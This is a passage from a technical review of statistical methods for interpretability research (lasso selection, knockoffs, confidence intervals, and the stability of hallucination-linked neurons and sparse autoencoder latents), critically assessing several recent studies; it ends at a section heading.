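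One exception might matter for neural networks. If the researcher knows the noise level and that the features are uncorrelated with variance one, intervals of the usual length are possible for $k$ up to order $n/\log p$. If the researcher also fits the lasso on separate examples, the leaks average to zero, so they add a little noise to the estimate but no bias. Activations are correlated, so the exact result doesn't apply. Still, a researcher can run a model on any amount of unlabelled text to learn how its activations vary together, which researchers in most sciences can't do with their variables. This could help when labels are expensive, although estimating a full covariance matrix for 348,160 neurons would take a great deal of text.

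### Double selection for one feature named in advance

A researcher who cares about one particular neuron, perhaps because another laboratory reported it, doesn't need 348,160 intervals. Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen developed *double selection* for this problem. It treats the named neuron as the feature of interest and all the others as controls:

1. Run a lasso that predicts the behaviour score from the controls, and keep the controls it selects.
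2. Run a second lasso that predicts the named neuron's activation from the controls, and keep those as well.
3. Regress the score by least squares on the named neuron and every control from either list, and compute the usual interval for the neuron's coefficient.

The second step protects against the most harmful omissions. Suppose a control has a correlation of 0.5 with the named neuron and a coefficient just under the selection threshold of 5.05 standard errors. If the first lasso doesn't select the control and the researcher stops there, the named neuron's coefficient is biased by about 2.5 standard errors. With 2,000 examples, a correlation of 0.5 is 22 standard errors from zero, so the second lasso will almost certainly select the control.

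Both lassos can still miss a control that is weakly related to both the score and the named neuron. The bias from omitting it depends on the product of these two relationships. With both at the threshold of 0.113, the product is 0.013, or 0.57 standard errors. One such omission would lower interval coverage only modestly, but several that bias the estimate in the same direction might lower it substantially.

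The number of relevant controls therefore has to be small here too. Javanmard and Montanari give the requirement as $s^2\log p/n \to 0$, and the left side is 7.8 for 35 relevant neurons and 2,000 examples. The method also assumes that a small number of controls predict the named neuron. But it needs only two lassos and one ordinary regression, and it gives a uniform guarantee without a minimum-signal condition. It suits confirming an earlier finding on new data, but the researcher must name the neuron before looking at those data.

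### Choosing which intervals to report

Computing an interval for every candidate doesn't remove the selection problem if the researcher reports only those that exclude zero. Suppose 35 of 348,160 neurons are relevant and every debiased interval has exactly 95% coverage. About 17,400 intervals for irrelevant neurons will exclude zero by chance, so about 99.8% of the reported intervals will be wrong.

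One solution is to make all the intervals valid at the same time. A Bonferroni correction for 348,160 neurons uses 5.26 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96, so the intervals are 2.7 times as wide. The researcher can then report any subset, including the neurons that a lasso or adaptive lasso selected. When the estimates are strongly correlated, a correction based on their estimated correlations can be much less conservative, as Van de Geer and colleagues note.

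Researchers who mainly want a reliable list of features can settle for controlling the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false selections among all selections. If a procedure keeps this rate at 10%, one entry in ten is false on average over repeated experiments, though any particular list can contain a larger share. Controlling the rate doesn't provide effect sizes or intervals, and it doesn't limit how many relevant features the procedure misses.

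### Model-X knockoffs

*Knockoffs* are artificial features that serve as controls. The researcher generates one for each real feature without looking at the behaviour score. Swapping any set of real features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the features unchanged.

The researcher then fits a model to the originals and knockoffs together and computes a statistic for each feature, for example

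$$W_j = |\hat\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j| ,$$

where $\tilde\beta_j$ is the knockoff's coefficient. If a feature is null, the fit has no reason to prefer it to its knockoff, so $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are false. The procedure selects all features with $W_j \ge t$, using the smallest $t$ for which

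$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q ,$$

where $q$ is the target false discovery rate. The 1 in the numerator makes the guarantee exact at any sample size. It also means that at $q = 0.1$ the procedure selects at least ten features or none, so it isn't suited to a behaviour that depends on only three or four.

In the *model-X* version, the researcher must know the distribution of the features but needn't assume anything about how the score depends on them. The relationship can be nonlinear, many features can matter, and their effects can be weak. A feature is "null" here if it adds no information about the score once all the other candidates are known. In a correct linear or logistic model without redundant features, this is the same as a full-model coefficient of zero.

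### Knockoffs for SAE latents

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied this method to an SAE with 32,768 latents, trained on one layer of Pythia-70M. The data were 4,096 examples from a set of movie reviews labelled positive or negative. Because the method needed an estimate of the latents' covariance matrix, Enkhbayar kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation. He computed the statistics by fitting a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to these latents and their knockoffs. With a target false discovery rate of 0.1, the procedure selected 129 latents.

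The threshold was 0.158. Under the selection rule, at most 11 latents had a statistic of −0.158 or lower, far fewer than the 129 selected. If the knockoffs were valid, this would be good evidence that most of the selected latents carry information about sentiment.

But the knockoffs came from a normal distribution with the latents' estimated means and covariances, and SAE latents are far from normal because they are never negative and are often exactly zero. For example, the latent with the third-highest statistic was active on only 5.2% of the inputs. Its knockoff is a linear combination of the latents plus continuous noise, so it can be negative and is almost never exactly zero. Swapping the two would clearly change the distribution.

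The abstract mentions this normal "surrogate" and makes the guarantee conditional on the standard model-X assumptions, but the paper's list of contributions claims finite-sample control of the false discovery rate without assuming normality. That claim is wrong for the knockoffs the paper uses, because the theorem requires knockoffs that match the true distribution and these do not.

Theory for approximate knockoffs doesn't justify the claim. *Knockoffs Inference under Privacy Constraints* (2025) shows that the error rate is controlled in large samples if the approximate statistics are close enough to ideal ones, but Enkhbayar doesn't check how close they are.

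The actual false discovery rate might still be near 10%, because a lasso depends largely on means and covariances, which the normal knockoffs match approximately. The risk of a higher rate is greatest when a latent's effect on the label is curved. A null latent that is nonlinearly related to that latent can help a linear formula approximate the curve, while its normal knockoff can't, so the lasso will tend to select the null latent over its knockoff. A researcher could measure the size of this problem by generating artificial labels from a known subset of the real latents and counting the false selections, but Enkhbayar reports no such test.

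The evidence offered instead is weak. The average statistic of the selected latents was 5.4 times the average absolute value among the rest, which Enkhbayar takes as a sign of genuine separation. But a cutoff produces a gap even in pure normal noise, where the top quarter would average about twice the average absolute value of the rest. The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the examples used to fit it. All results come from one random seed, and a new draw of knockoffs could select a somewhat different list.

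Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry relevant information and 75% don't. The 75% claim doesn't follow, because the procedure gives no guarantee about the latents it leaves out, and some of those may have effects too weak for it to detect. Enkhbayar also interprets latents with strongly negative statistics as misleading patterns, but in the theory a null latent gets a negative statistic half the time by chance.

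The cut from 32,768 latents to 512 didn't use the labels, so it doesn't favour latents that happen to match them. But it left 98% of the dictionary untested, and Enkhbayar acknowledges that it may have removed rare but important latents. It also changed the null hypothesis, which is now that a latent adds nothing to the other 511. The procedure can therefore correctly select a latent that only stands in for a discarded one. *Sparse minimum Redundancy Maximum Relevance for feature selection* (2025) keeps rare latents under consideration by screening the features on one part of the data and running knockoffs for the survivors on the rest. The hypothesis still refers only to the features that pass the screen.

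These results also don't establish which latents are "real", because the labels describe the reviews rather than Pythia's behaviour. Even a perfect knockoff procedure would show only that a latent carries information about a review's sentiment beyond what the other candidates carry, and the model might never use that information. Replacing the labels with the model's own outputs would bring the analysis closer to explaining the model's behaviour, but the result would still be an association. Enkhbayar concedes that association doesn't imply causal importance and suggests combining knockoffs with interventions. Sequential tests based on ablation, which removes a feature from the model's computation, address the causal question more directly.

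### Testing a whole dictionary

*Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) presents a framework for social scientists who want to find themes in text, which tests thousands of SAE latents at once. The framework records whether each latent is active anywhere in a text, then tests a separate hypothesis about each latent's probability of being active, such as whether that probability is the same in two groups.

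Carlson controls the probability of making $k$ or more false rejections. With $k = 1$, this is the probability of any false rejection, and a larger $k$ allows more discoveries. The critical values come from a bootstrap that multiplies each text's deviation from the average by random noise and recomputes all the statistics together. This preserves the correlations among latents, so the method doesn't need to assume that they are independent or normally distributed.

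One application uses 1,033 answers from an experiment about a tweet opposing cuts to police budgets. Participants explained why someone might have joined the campaign behind the tweet. Two randomly chosen groups saw versions of the tweet that differed only in whether its author had joined before or after reading an article on the subject. Carlson tested 12,005 latents for differences between the groups, with $\alpha = 0.05$:

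| Permitted error | Discoveries |
|---|---|
| At most a 5% chance of 1 or more false rejections | 2 |
| At most a 5% chance of 5 or more false rejections | 11 |

The two latents in the first row respond to mentions of articles, and the group difference was about 13 percentage points for each. The longer list adds, among others, a latent for words expressing uncertainty, which differed by 13 points in the opposite direction. The guarantee permits up to four false rejections, so more than a third of the 11 could be false. Knockoffs with a target of 0.1 are designed to give a lower share of errors on average, but they don't limit the probability that a particular list has a high share of errors.

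Carlson's guarantee holds only in the limit, for a small fixed $k$. For bounded data, the theory requires $k^8\log^5(pn)/n$ to approach zero, but in this application this quantity is about 1,100 even for $k = 1$. Such conditions are usually much stricter than necessary, so the method may still work well at this sample size, but the theorem is weak evidence that it does.

The second application uses 503 survey answers about the causes of inflation to compute simultaneous intervals for latents' probabilities of being active. The interval for a latent that responds to political commentary is 84.3% to 94.2%. Carlson also reports 818 discoveries, meaning latents whose probability of being active differs significantly from zero. Unlike the intervals, this count isn't informative, because all 3,915 latents in the test were active at least once, which already proves that their probabilities aren't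 zero.

These are intervals for how often a latent is active, so the sparsity limit on regression coefficients doesn't apply. A researcher could use the same approach to compare each neuron's average activation in true and false answers. That would be much easier to justify than computing intervals for 348,160 full-model coefficients, but it would measure something different, since a neuron's average can differ between the two groups simply because the neuron is correlated with another one that matters.

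### Error rates for groups of features

When several neurons are near-duplicates, it may make more sense to select them as a group than individually. *The knockoff filter for FDR control in group-sparse and multitask regression* (2016) generates knockoffs for whole groups and counts false discoveries by group. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate in Transformational Sparsity* (2021) covers a different case, where a linear transformation of the coefficients is sparse. For example, most differences between neighbouring coefficients might be zero even though the coefficients themselves aren't.

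*Split Group Knockoffs* (2026) combines the two ideas. It proves control of the group-level false discovery rate and, under further conditions, consistent recovery of the right groups. It applies the method to language models' outputs, not to neurons or SAE latents, and finds that disagreement between models is concentrated in subjects that demand more complex reasoning.

A group guarantee for groups of similar neurons would limit the share of selected groups that contain no relevant neuron. A researcher could then report that at least one neuron in a selected group probably carries information about the behaviour score beyond what the other groups carry, but not which neuron it is or how large its effect is.

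## Whether real activations meet the assumptions

The guarantees in the previous sections depend on how strongly the features are correlated, how many of them matter, how large their effects are, and where the randomness in the data comes from. Researchers have measured some of these in language models, but mostly not to test a regression theorem, so applying their results to these guarantees takes some arithmetic.

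### Correlation among the selected neurons

The most direct evidence comes from Cavus and colleagues, who re-examined the H-Neurons study in Gemma 3 4B and in MedGemma 4B, a medical model with the same architecture. They took 2,000 questions from each of TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open and sampled ten answers per question. They judged the answers with a text-matching rule, counted refusals as wrong, and kept a question only if all ten answers contained the reference answer or none did. They then fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to the contribution scores of all 348,160 neurons and kept every neuron with a nonzero coefficient, positive or negative.

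The table shows how well the selected neurons identified false answers in held-out data. AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a random false answer a higher score than a random true one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Dataset | Gemma: neurons kept | Gemma: AUROC | MedGemma: neurons kept | MedGemma: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 9 | 0.811 | 4 | 0.735 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 0.974 | 7 | 0.955 |
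| NQ-Open | 4 | 0.628 | 2 | 0.612 |

Detection therefore replicated, although only weakly on NQ-Open. Cavus and colleagues add that their margins exceed the original ones on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but they compare two different measures, an AUROC minus 0.5 and a difference in accuracy between H-Neurons and random neurons.

They then ran several diagnostics on the Gemma selections. The TriviaQA row comes from a separate run that kept ten neurons instead of nine.

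| Dataset | Neurons kept | Correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | Bootstrap overlap | Also ranked at the top by ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with some neuron that the lasso left out. The highest correlation for each selected neuron ranged from 0.613 to 0.973. Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the neurons were independent, the largest correlation among all the candidates would be about 0.11 with 2,000 examples, and it would reach 0.7 only with fewer than about 40. However, Cavus and colleagues don't report the same figure for randomly chosen neurons, so the H-Neurons may be no more correlated than neurons in general.

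These correlations make it hard to satisfy partial orthogonality, the condition that lets an adaptive lasso take its weights from separate regressions on each feature. If a relevant neuron has a correlation of 0.9 with a null neuron, the null neuron's marginal coefficient is 90% as large, and the two get almost the same penalty. The restricted eigenvalue condition can still hold, but with a small constant. For a pair with a correlation of 0.973, $\phi^2$ can be at most $1 - 0.973^2 = 0.053$. Zhao, Shojaie and Witten's theorem about naive intervals then requires coefficients at least 19 times as large as with $\phi = 1$. If a researcher includes both neurons in a regression, the interval for each is 4.3 times as wide as it would be without the correlation.

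The ordinary lasso's condition for selecting the right features depends on how well several relevant neurons together reproduce an irrelevant one, as in Zou's four-variable example, so pairwise correlations aren't enough to check whether it holds.

The last column compares the lasso's selection with a ridge regression on the same data. Cavus and colleagues ranked all neurons by the size of their ridge weights and took the top ones, as many as the lasso had kept. Only 3 of the 22 lasso selections were among them. This is a strict test, since a neuron ranked 11th out of 348,160 would count as a disagreement. But Zou recommended ridge for the adaptive lasso's initial estimates when features are highly correlated. Weights based on this ridge regression would favour mostly different neurons, so the adaptive lasso could easily return a different list from the ordinary lasso's.

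Other results in the study also suggest that many different sets of neurons carry the signal. The TriviaQA and BioASQ selections shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Yet the classifier trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ.

Finally, Cavus and colleagues set the nine TriviaQA neurons to zero while Gemma answered 500 held-out questions, and accuracy fell from 0.496 to 0.472. In MedGemma, suppressing seven neurons lowered accuracy on BioASQ from 0.486 to 0.477. The researchers say that random neurons from the same layers don't reproduce these effects, and they list a "random baseline" of 0.482 for Gemma and 0.504 for MedGemma. But they don't say whether the random neurons were suppressed or amplified. If they were suppressed, this lowered Gemma's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, more than half of the 2.4-point drop for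 the selected neurons. The reported p-values compare the suppressed model with the unedited one, so they don't test whether the selected neurons matter more than random ones.

### Stability of the selected set

Cavus and colleagues refitted the lasso on five resampled datasets. For each pair of refits, they computed the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons selected by both divided by the number selected by either. The bootstrap figures in the table are averages of this index over the pairs. If the refits kept about as many neurons as the original fits, two refits typically shared 6 of 10 neurons on TriviaQA, 6 or 7 of 8 on BioASQ, and 2 or 3 of 4 on NQ-Open.

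Five resamples are enough to cast doubt on the argument that naive intervals work because the lasso selects the same features in nearly every sample. If it selected the same set 99% of the time, there would be a 95% chance that all five refits agreed, which would make the average overlap 1. The observed overlaps are far below 1 on all three datasets.

But five resamples give little information about any particular neuron. If the lasso selects a neuron in all five, the data are compatible with a true selection frequency as low as 55%. A neuron with a true frequency of 80% has only a 33% chance of appearing in all five. The average overlap is also imprecise, because the ten pairs come from only five fits.

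In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) used many more resamples on a related problem, the discovery of *circuits*, which are small sets of connections inside a model that together produce a behaviour. The methods they tested estimate the effect of editing each connection, average the estimates over prompts, and keep the connections with the largest averages. These methods don't use the lasso, but their last step also makes a selection from noisy estimates. They tested the methods on three simple tasks, such as subject-verb agreement, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

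Across 100 bootstrap datasets, the average overlap between circuits was 0.561, close to the figures for H-Neurons. It was 0.790 with new prompts from the same kind of source and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. A bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the distinct original examples and repeats some of them, so it may make a method look less stable than fresh data would. The H-Neurons figures could understate stability for the same reason. Méloux and colleagues suggest using at least 100 resamples and calling a circuit stable only if the overlap is above 0.8, but they describe this threshold as tentative.

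They also computed exact effects in GPT-2 small and found that the effect of a connection often had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. They regard this as high variability, and it does make a single prompt a poor guide, but an average over 100 independent prompts would still be 20 standard errors from zero. The instability therefore probably comes mostly from connections near the cutoff and from the fast approximations that researchers use in larger models, which often gave estimates with a standard deviation larger than their mean. In some cases, the choice of method mattered more than the choice of data. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, some changes to how the method estimated or averaged effects produced circuits with an overlap of less than 0.1 with a typical circuit.

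The number of H-Neurons selected seems to depend on such choices too. A personal project page, *Pipeline, evaluation, and the measurement contract*, describes a replication on a Gemma model that kept 38 neurons with positive weights. Cavus and colleagues kept nine on the same dataset at the same penalty setting, but labelled the data differently.

The instability isn't limited to Gemma. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, fitted similar classifiers in five other models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters, covering six domains and two styles of prompt. They repeated each of the 60 experiments with five random seeds. The overlap between the selected sets averaged 0.467 and ranged from 0.351 to 0.640. They conclude that the neurons reflect real signal rather than a particular random initialisation. However, the lasso problem is convex, so on identical data every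 starting point should lead to practically the same solution. The differences presumably come from different splits of the data, or from a solver that stopped too early. If the data did change, the differences are further evidence that the selected set varies from sample to sample.

Vaddi and Vaddi also found that the average AUROC fell from 0.783 within a domain to 0.563 in other domains. A large drop is not surprising, because some of their tasks, such as judging the sentiment of financial phrases, are very different from trivia questions. Still, the "true" coefficients depend on the population of questions as well as the model, so an interval from one domain provides little information about the coefficients in another.

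### A few strong effects or many weak ones

With 2,000 examples and 348,160 candidate neurons, the oracle theorems require at most a few dozen relevant neurons, each with a fairly large coefficient. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on whether signals about correctness meet these conditions.

In one analysis, Cho and colleagues took an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 6 of GPT-2, and correlated each latent with whether an answer was correct. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. After a Bonferroni correction, 307 latents correlated significantly with correctness. The strongest correlation was 0.238, so no single latent explained more than 5.7% of the variance in correctness. Linear probes, which can use a whole activation vector, explained at least 35%. Cho and colleagues conclude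 that many features share the signal.

That is a reasonable conclusion if the alternative is that one or two latents account for the whole association with correctness. It doesn't establish that 307 latents have nonzero full-model coefficients, because a null latent can be correlated with correctness through a relevant one. The 307 latents must overlap a great deal. Suppose the analysis used two answers for each of the 817 questions. A correlation then had to be at least about 0.12 to pass the corrected test, so each significant latent explains at least 1.4% of the variance in correctness by itself. If the latents were uncorrelated, these shares would add up, and the 307 latents would explain more than 400% of the variance.

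So the number of relevant latents could be much smaller than 307. If they were uncorrelated and each as strong as the strongest one, seven would be enough to reach 35%. The comparison with the probes is also uneven, because the latents come from layer 6, but the best layer for probes in GPT-2 was layer 11, where better latents might exist.

Cho and colleagues' results explain why a simple signal can look weak in every single feature. In 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters, they compressed the activations to between 1 and 32 dimensions and trained a probe on the result. Performance always peaked between 2 and 8 dimensions. Within that small space, a rule that used only an activation's distances to the average correct and average incorrect answers worked about as well as a trained probe.

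A signal with few dimensions can involve many neurons. One direction in a 768-dimensional activation space can have a nonzero component on every axis, and hundreds of neurons can each contribute a little to it. A lasso may then select ten neurons that predict well because they are all noisy copies of the same signal, even though the true regression has hundreds of small coefficients. The H-Neurons results are compatible with this explanation, but also with a few strong neurons correlated with others that add little or nothing to the prediction, since eight neurons gave an AUROC of 0.974 on BioASQ.

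Telling these possibilities apart requires knowing how the full-model coefficients are distributed, especially near the selection threshold. None of these studies estimates that distribution, so the minimum-signal condition remains untested for neurons and SAE latents.

### Scores that the prompt determines

Most of the theorems assume the behaviour score is a linear formula plus random noise. But the prompt fully determines a score such as the log-probability of a given answer.

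Correctness is nearly as predictable, even when researchers sample the answers at random. In the replication described in *Pipeline, evaluation, and the measurement contract*, 3,115 of 3,500 questions passed the H-Neurons filter, which keeps only questions with ten consistent results out of ten. So for at least 89% of the questions, the question largely determined whether the answer would be right.

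The regression error is therefore mostly the part of the score that a linear formula can't capture, and it depends on the same activations as the score does. A small example shows why this matters. Let $x$ be a feature with a standard normal distribution, and suppose the model computes

$$y = x + x^2$$

exactly. The best linear prediction is $1 + x$, so the coefficient is 1 and the error is $x^2 - 1$. This error is uncorrelated with $x$, but $x$ determines it completely. The usual formula for the standard error assumes that the error has the same variance at every value of $x$, and gives $\sqrt{2/n}$. The correct value is $\sqrt{10/n}$, because the error is largest at extreme values of $x$, which have the most influence on the slope. The usual 95% interval is therefore too narrow by a factor of 2.2, and its coverage in large samples is 62%.

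Robust standard errors do not assume constant variance, so they fix this problem for a feature chosen in advance or on separate data. The problem remains for methods that treat the features as fixed and the scores as noisy, such as the exact conditional intervals of Lee, Sun and colleagues. Those methods define coverage over repeated samples in which the same prompts receive new scores, but a log-probability score is always the same for a given prompt.

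Misspecification also undermines sparsity, because a feature that plays no part in computing $y$ can get a nonzero coefficient by helping a linear formula approximate the curve. Many of the hundreds of thousands of candidates could help a little in this way. A linear approximation to a neural network therefore probably has nonzero true coefficients for more than a few dozen neurons, although most of the coefficients could be very small.

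### Repeated questions and tokens

Researchers often take several rows of data from the same question. The effective sample size is then different from the number of rows. If $n$ rows come in groups of $m$, it is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r},$$

where $r$ is the correlation, between two rows in the same group, of the product of the feature and the regression error. If $r = 1$, the extra rows add nothing, and if $r = 0$, every row counts in full.

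If a researcher uses 100 tokens from each of 2,000 responses and $r$ is only 0.2, the 200,000 rows carry about as much information as 9,600 independent ones. A standard error that ignores the grouping is too small by a factor of 4.6, and a 95% interval based on it has 33% coverage. The effect on selection is at least as bad, because a threshold set at 5.05 of these standard errors equals only 1.1 correct ones, and about 27% of null features would pass it.

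Standard software also produces paired rows. By default, Cavus's hprobes toolkit, documented in *How It Works*, takes two rows from each multiple-choice question. One comes from the predicted answer and is labeled according to whether that answer is right. The other comes from the end of the prompt and is always labeled 0.

Cavus and colleagues' suppression experiment probably has the same problem. They used 500 questions with five random seeds. If each seed had used a new set of 500 questions, Gemma's accuracy would have varied by about 0.022 from seed to seed, but the reported spread is about 0.003, so the seeds must have used mostly the same questions. In MedGemma, suppression produced a net change of only four or five questions out of 500. An exact version of the test they used gives a p-value of at least 0.06 for a change that small, so the reported p-value of 0.026 probably comes from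 treating five answers to the same question as independent evidence.

Dependence can also make a comparison more precise. Cho and colleagues compared a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. If the question's topic raises or lowers a latent for both answers, the topic's effect cancels out in the comparison, and a test that ignores the pairing is too cautious. They also kept both answers to a question in the same fold, so that no probe was evaluated on a question it had been trained on.

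In all these cases, researchers can resample or split the data by question instead of by row, and compute standard errors clustered by question. They would also have to set the penalty using the number of questions instead of rows.

### SAE latents change with the training run

Unlike neurons, which are fixed parts of a model, SAE latents are themselves estimates. Training starts from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to a different dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed. They compared latents by the direction that activates them and by the direction they write. They counted a latent as shared if both comparisons matched it to the same latent in another SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (identical directions have a similarity of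 1).

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared. It used a less strict definition of reappearance, which requires only that the latents write similar directions. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) used the stricter definition and varied the amount of training data instead of the seed. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs enforce sparsity by keeping only the largest activations, while the ReLU SAEs in the table penalize the sum of activations.

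| Model and SAE | Comparison | Latents that recur |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 131,000 latents | Two seeds | 30% |
| Pythia-160M, 32,768 latents | Two seeds | 42% |
| GPT-2, TopK, 16,384 latents | At least 95% of other seeds | 52% |
| GPT-2, ReLU, 16,384 latents | At least 95% of other seeds | 76–81% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 5 million and 500 million tokens | 2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 50 million and 500 million tokens | 29% |
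| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 5 million and 500 million tokens | 28% |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 50 million and 500 million tokens | 47% |

The ReLU SAEs were more stable but reconstructed GPT-2's activations less accurately. More training made the TopK SAEs more stable, but after 10 billion tokens about 8% of their latents still reappeared in almost no other run.

Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on small amounts of data often reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference SAE, even though few of their latents matched. In two of the three matched pairs that they print as examples, the latent has the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same random weights. SAEs with different seeds might therefore agree even less.

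The latents that a regression selects may be more reproducible than average. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents were active less often and contributed little to reconstruction or to predicting the next token. As a group, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every run, although their individual directions differed. So a group of latents, like a group of correlated neurons, may be reproducible even when no single member is.

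A latent and its close match may still behave differently in a regression, because the regression uses their activations on each example, not their directions. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested for this kind of difference in image models by removing a latent, separately removing its match from another seed's SAE, and comparing the changes in the model's output. Across three settings, removing the match closely reproduced the effect of removing the original latent for 12% to 70% of the pairs. These percentages may not carry over to language models, but the result shows that similar directions don't guarantee similar effects.

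An interval computed with one SAE leaves all this variation out. If $\hat b$ is the estimated coefficient of a latent that recurs, and $D$ is the dictionary, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat b) = E[\mathrm{Var}(\hat b \mid D)] + \mathrm{Var}(E[\hat b \mid D]).$$

The first term is the uncertainty from sampling questions, which is the only uncertainty the interval accounts for. The second is the variation in the coefficient from one dictionary to another. If the two are equal, a 95% interval from one dictionary would cover the average coefficient across dictionaries only 83% of the time. With four times as many questions, the interval would be half as wide and its coverage would fall to 62%. A latent that doesn't recur across dictionaries has no common coefficient for the interval to cover.

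This is a problem when a researcher describes the latent as a feature of the language model, but not when they only make claims about one published SAE, because that SAE's dictionary is fixed.

### Which assumptions fail, and in which models

| Assumption | Status | Models with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant and null features are only weakly correlated | Probably violated | Gemma 3 4B |
| The selected set is nearly the same in every sample | Violated under resampling | Gemma 3 4B, with similar results across seeds in five models of 3B to 8B |
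| Errors are independent of the features | Violated when the prompt fixes the score, unless the formula is exact | Any model |
| Rows are independent | Violated when questions or tokens repeat, but correctable | Any model |
| The candidate features are the same in every study | True for neurons, often false for SAE latents | GPT-2, Pythia-160M, Gemma-2-2B, Llama 3 8B |
| The lasso's condition on correlations and signs | Untested | None |
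| Few relevant features, all with large coefficients | Untested | Only indirect evidence from GPT-2 |

The regression studies cover small open models, so their results may not carry over to the largest current ones. In the circuit experiments, results were less stable for the Llama models than for the smaller GPT-2, and Paulo and Belrose found the lowest agreement between seeds in their largest model. Both findings are reasons not to assume larger models will fit the theorems better.

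## Whether a regression coefficient measures what drives the behaviour

Even if the assumptions in the previous section held and a 95% interval for a neuron's coefficient had exactly 95% coverage, the coefficient would still describe how the behaviour differs between prompts on which the neuron is more active and prompts on which it is less active. Researchers who ask what drives a behaviour usually want the intervention effect, which is how the behaviour changes on the same prompt when the neuron is edited.

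A neuron's full-model coefficient can differ from the effect of editing it even if the linear formula is exactly right, as the earlier example of two differently wired networks showed. An early neuron that affects the score only through a later one has a full-model coefficient of zero, but editing it still changes the score. When the candidates come from all layers, as in the H-Neurons study, full-model coefficients leave out every effect that passes through another candidate.

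More data narrows the interval around the coefficient but doesn't remove the difference between the coefficient and the intervention effect. A researcher who reads the interval as one for the intervention effect therefore becomes more confident in the wrong number.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example in which Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They ranked SAE latents with FDFI, a method that measures how much each latent helps to predict the answer's log-probability. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero raised the probability only to 0.353. Setting the 23rd-ranked latent to zero raised it to 0.403, although this edit was a quarter as large as the first. They chose the example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates a mismatch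 between a latent's rank and its effect on the output but doesn't show how common such mismatches are.

Coefficients can be useful even if they don't measure intervention effects. A classifier can detect false answers whether or not its neurons cause them. Coefficients can also help researchers choose what to test. Editing each of 348,160 neurons separately on 2,000 prompts would take about 700 million runs of the model, while testing 35 selected neurons takes 72,000, including 2,000 unedited runs. Movva and colleagues similarly use selected latents as a source of hypotheses to test on new texts.

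The point about detection seems right. Coefficients are good for choosing what to test only if features with large coefficients tend to have large effects.

### Intervention attribution

To compare the two, Guo and colleagues first define the effect of an edit. Let $H$ be the activations at one layer, at every token position after the first, and let $F(H)$ be the log-probability that the rest of the model then gives to the correct answer. An edit $\Delta(H)$ is a vector that the researcher adds to $H$. Its average effect over prompts is $E[F(H+\Delta(H)) - F(H)]$. The *intervention attribution* is the first-order approximation to this effect:

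$$\alpha(\Delta) = E\big[\Delta(H)^{\top}\nabla F(H)\big].$$

The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ gives the rate at which the log-probability changes as each activation changes. A researcher can compute it for a prompt with one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust a model's weights. The same gradient can be used for every latent at the layer, so 2,000 backward passes are enough to screen all the latents on 2,000 prompts.

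A latent's attribution can be large for one kind of edit and small for another. *Steering* adds the same multiple of the latent's direction on every prompt. *Zero-ablation* removes the latent's own contribution, so the edit is large where the latent is strongly active and zero where it is inactive.

### Why observed activations and outputs do not determine it

Suppose a researcher has observed two prompts, with activations (0, 0) and (1, 0) and scores 0 and 1. The formula $F(x) = x_1$ fits these data perfectly, but so do $x_1 + 100x_2$ and $x_1 - 100x_2$. Every correlation, coefficient and test statistic computed from the data is the same whichever formula is true. But adding 0.1 to $x_2$ changes the score by 0 under the first formula, 10 under the second and −10 under the third.

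Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $V$ be the space spanned by the differences between observed activations. If the average edit is not entirely in $V$, we can add to $F$ a linear function that is zero on $V$. This can give the attribution any value without changing any observation. In that case, no statistic based only on activations and scores can determine the attribution's size or sign.

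In their evaluation data, more than 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside the space spanned by the observed differences in activations. That is mostly because they analysed groups of at most 11 prompts, whose differences span at most ten dimensions, while the activations have thousands. With enough prompts, the differences could span the whole activation space, and the proof would no longer apply. The slope would still be ambiguous, because many curved functions with different slopes can pass through the same finite set of points. But a researcher with access to the model can avoid this problem by computing the gradient directly.

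### Curvature, omitted variables and edits that vary

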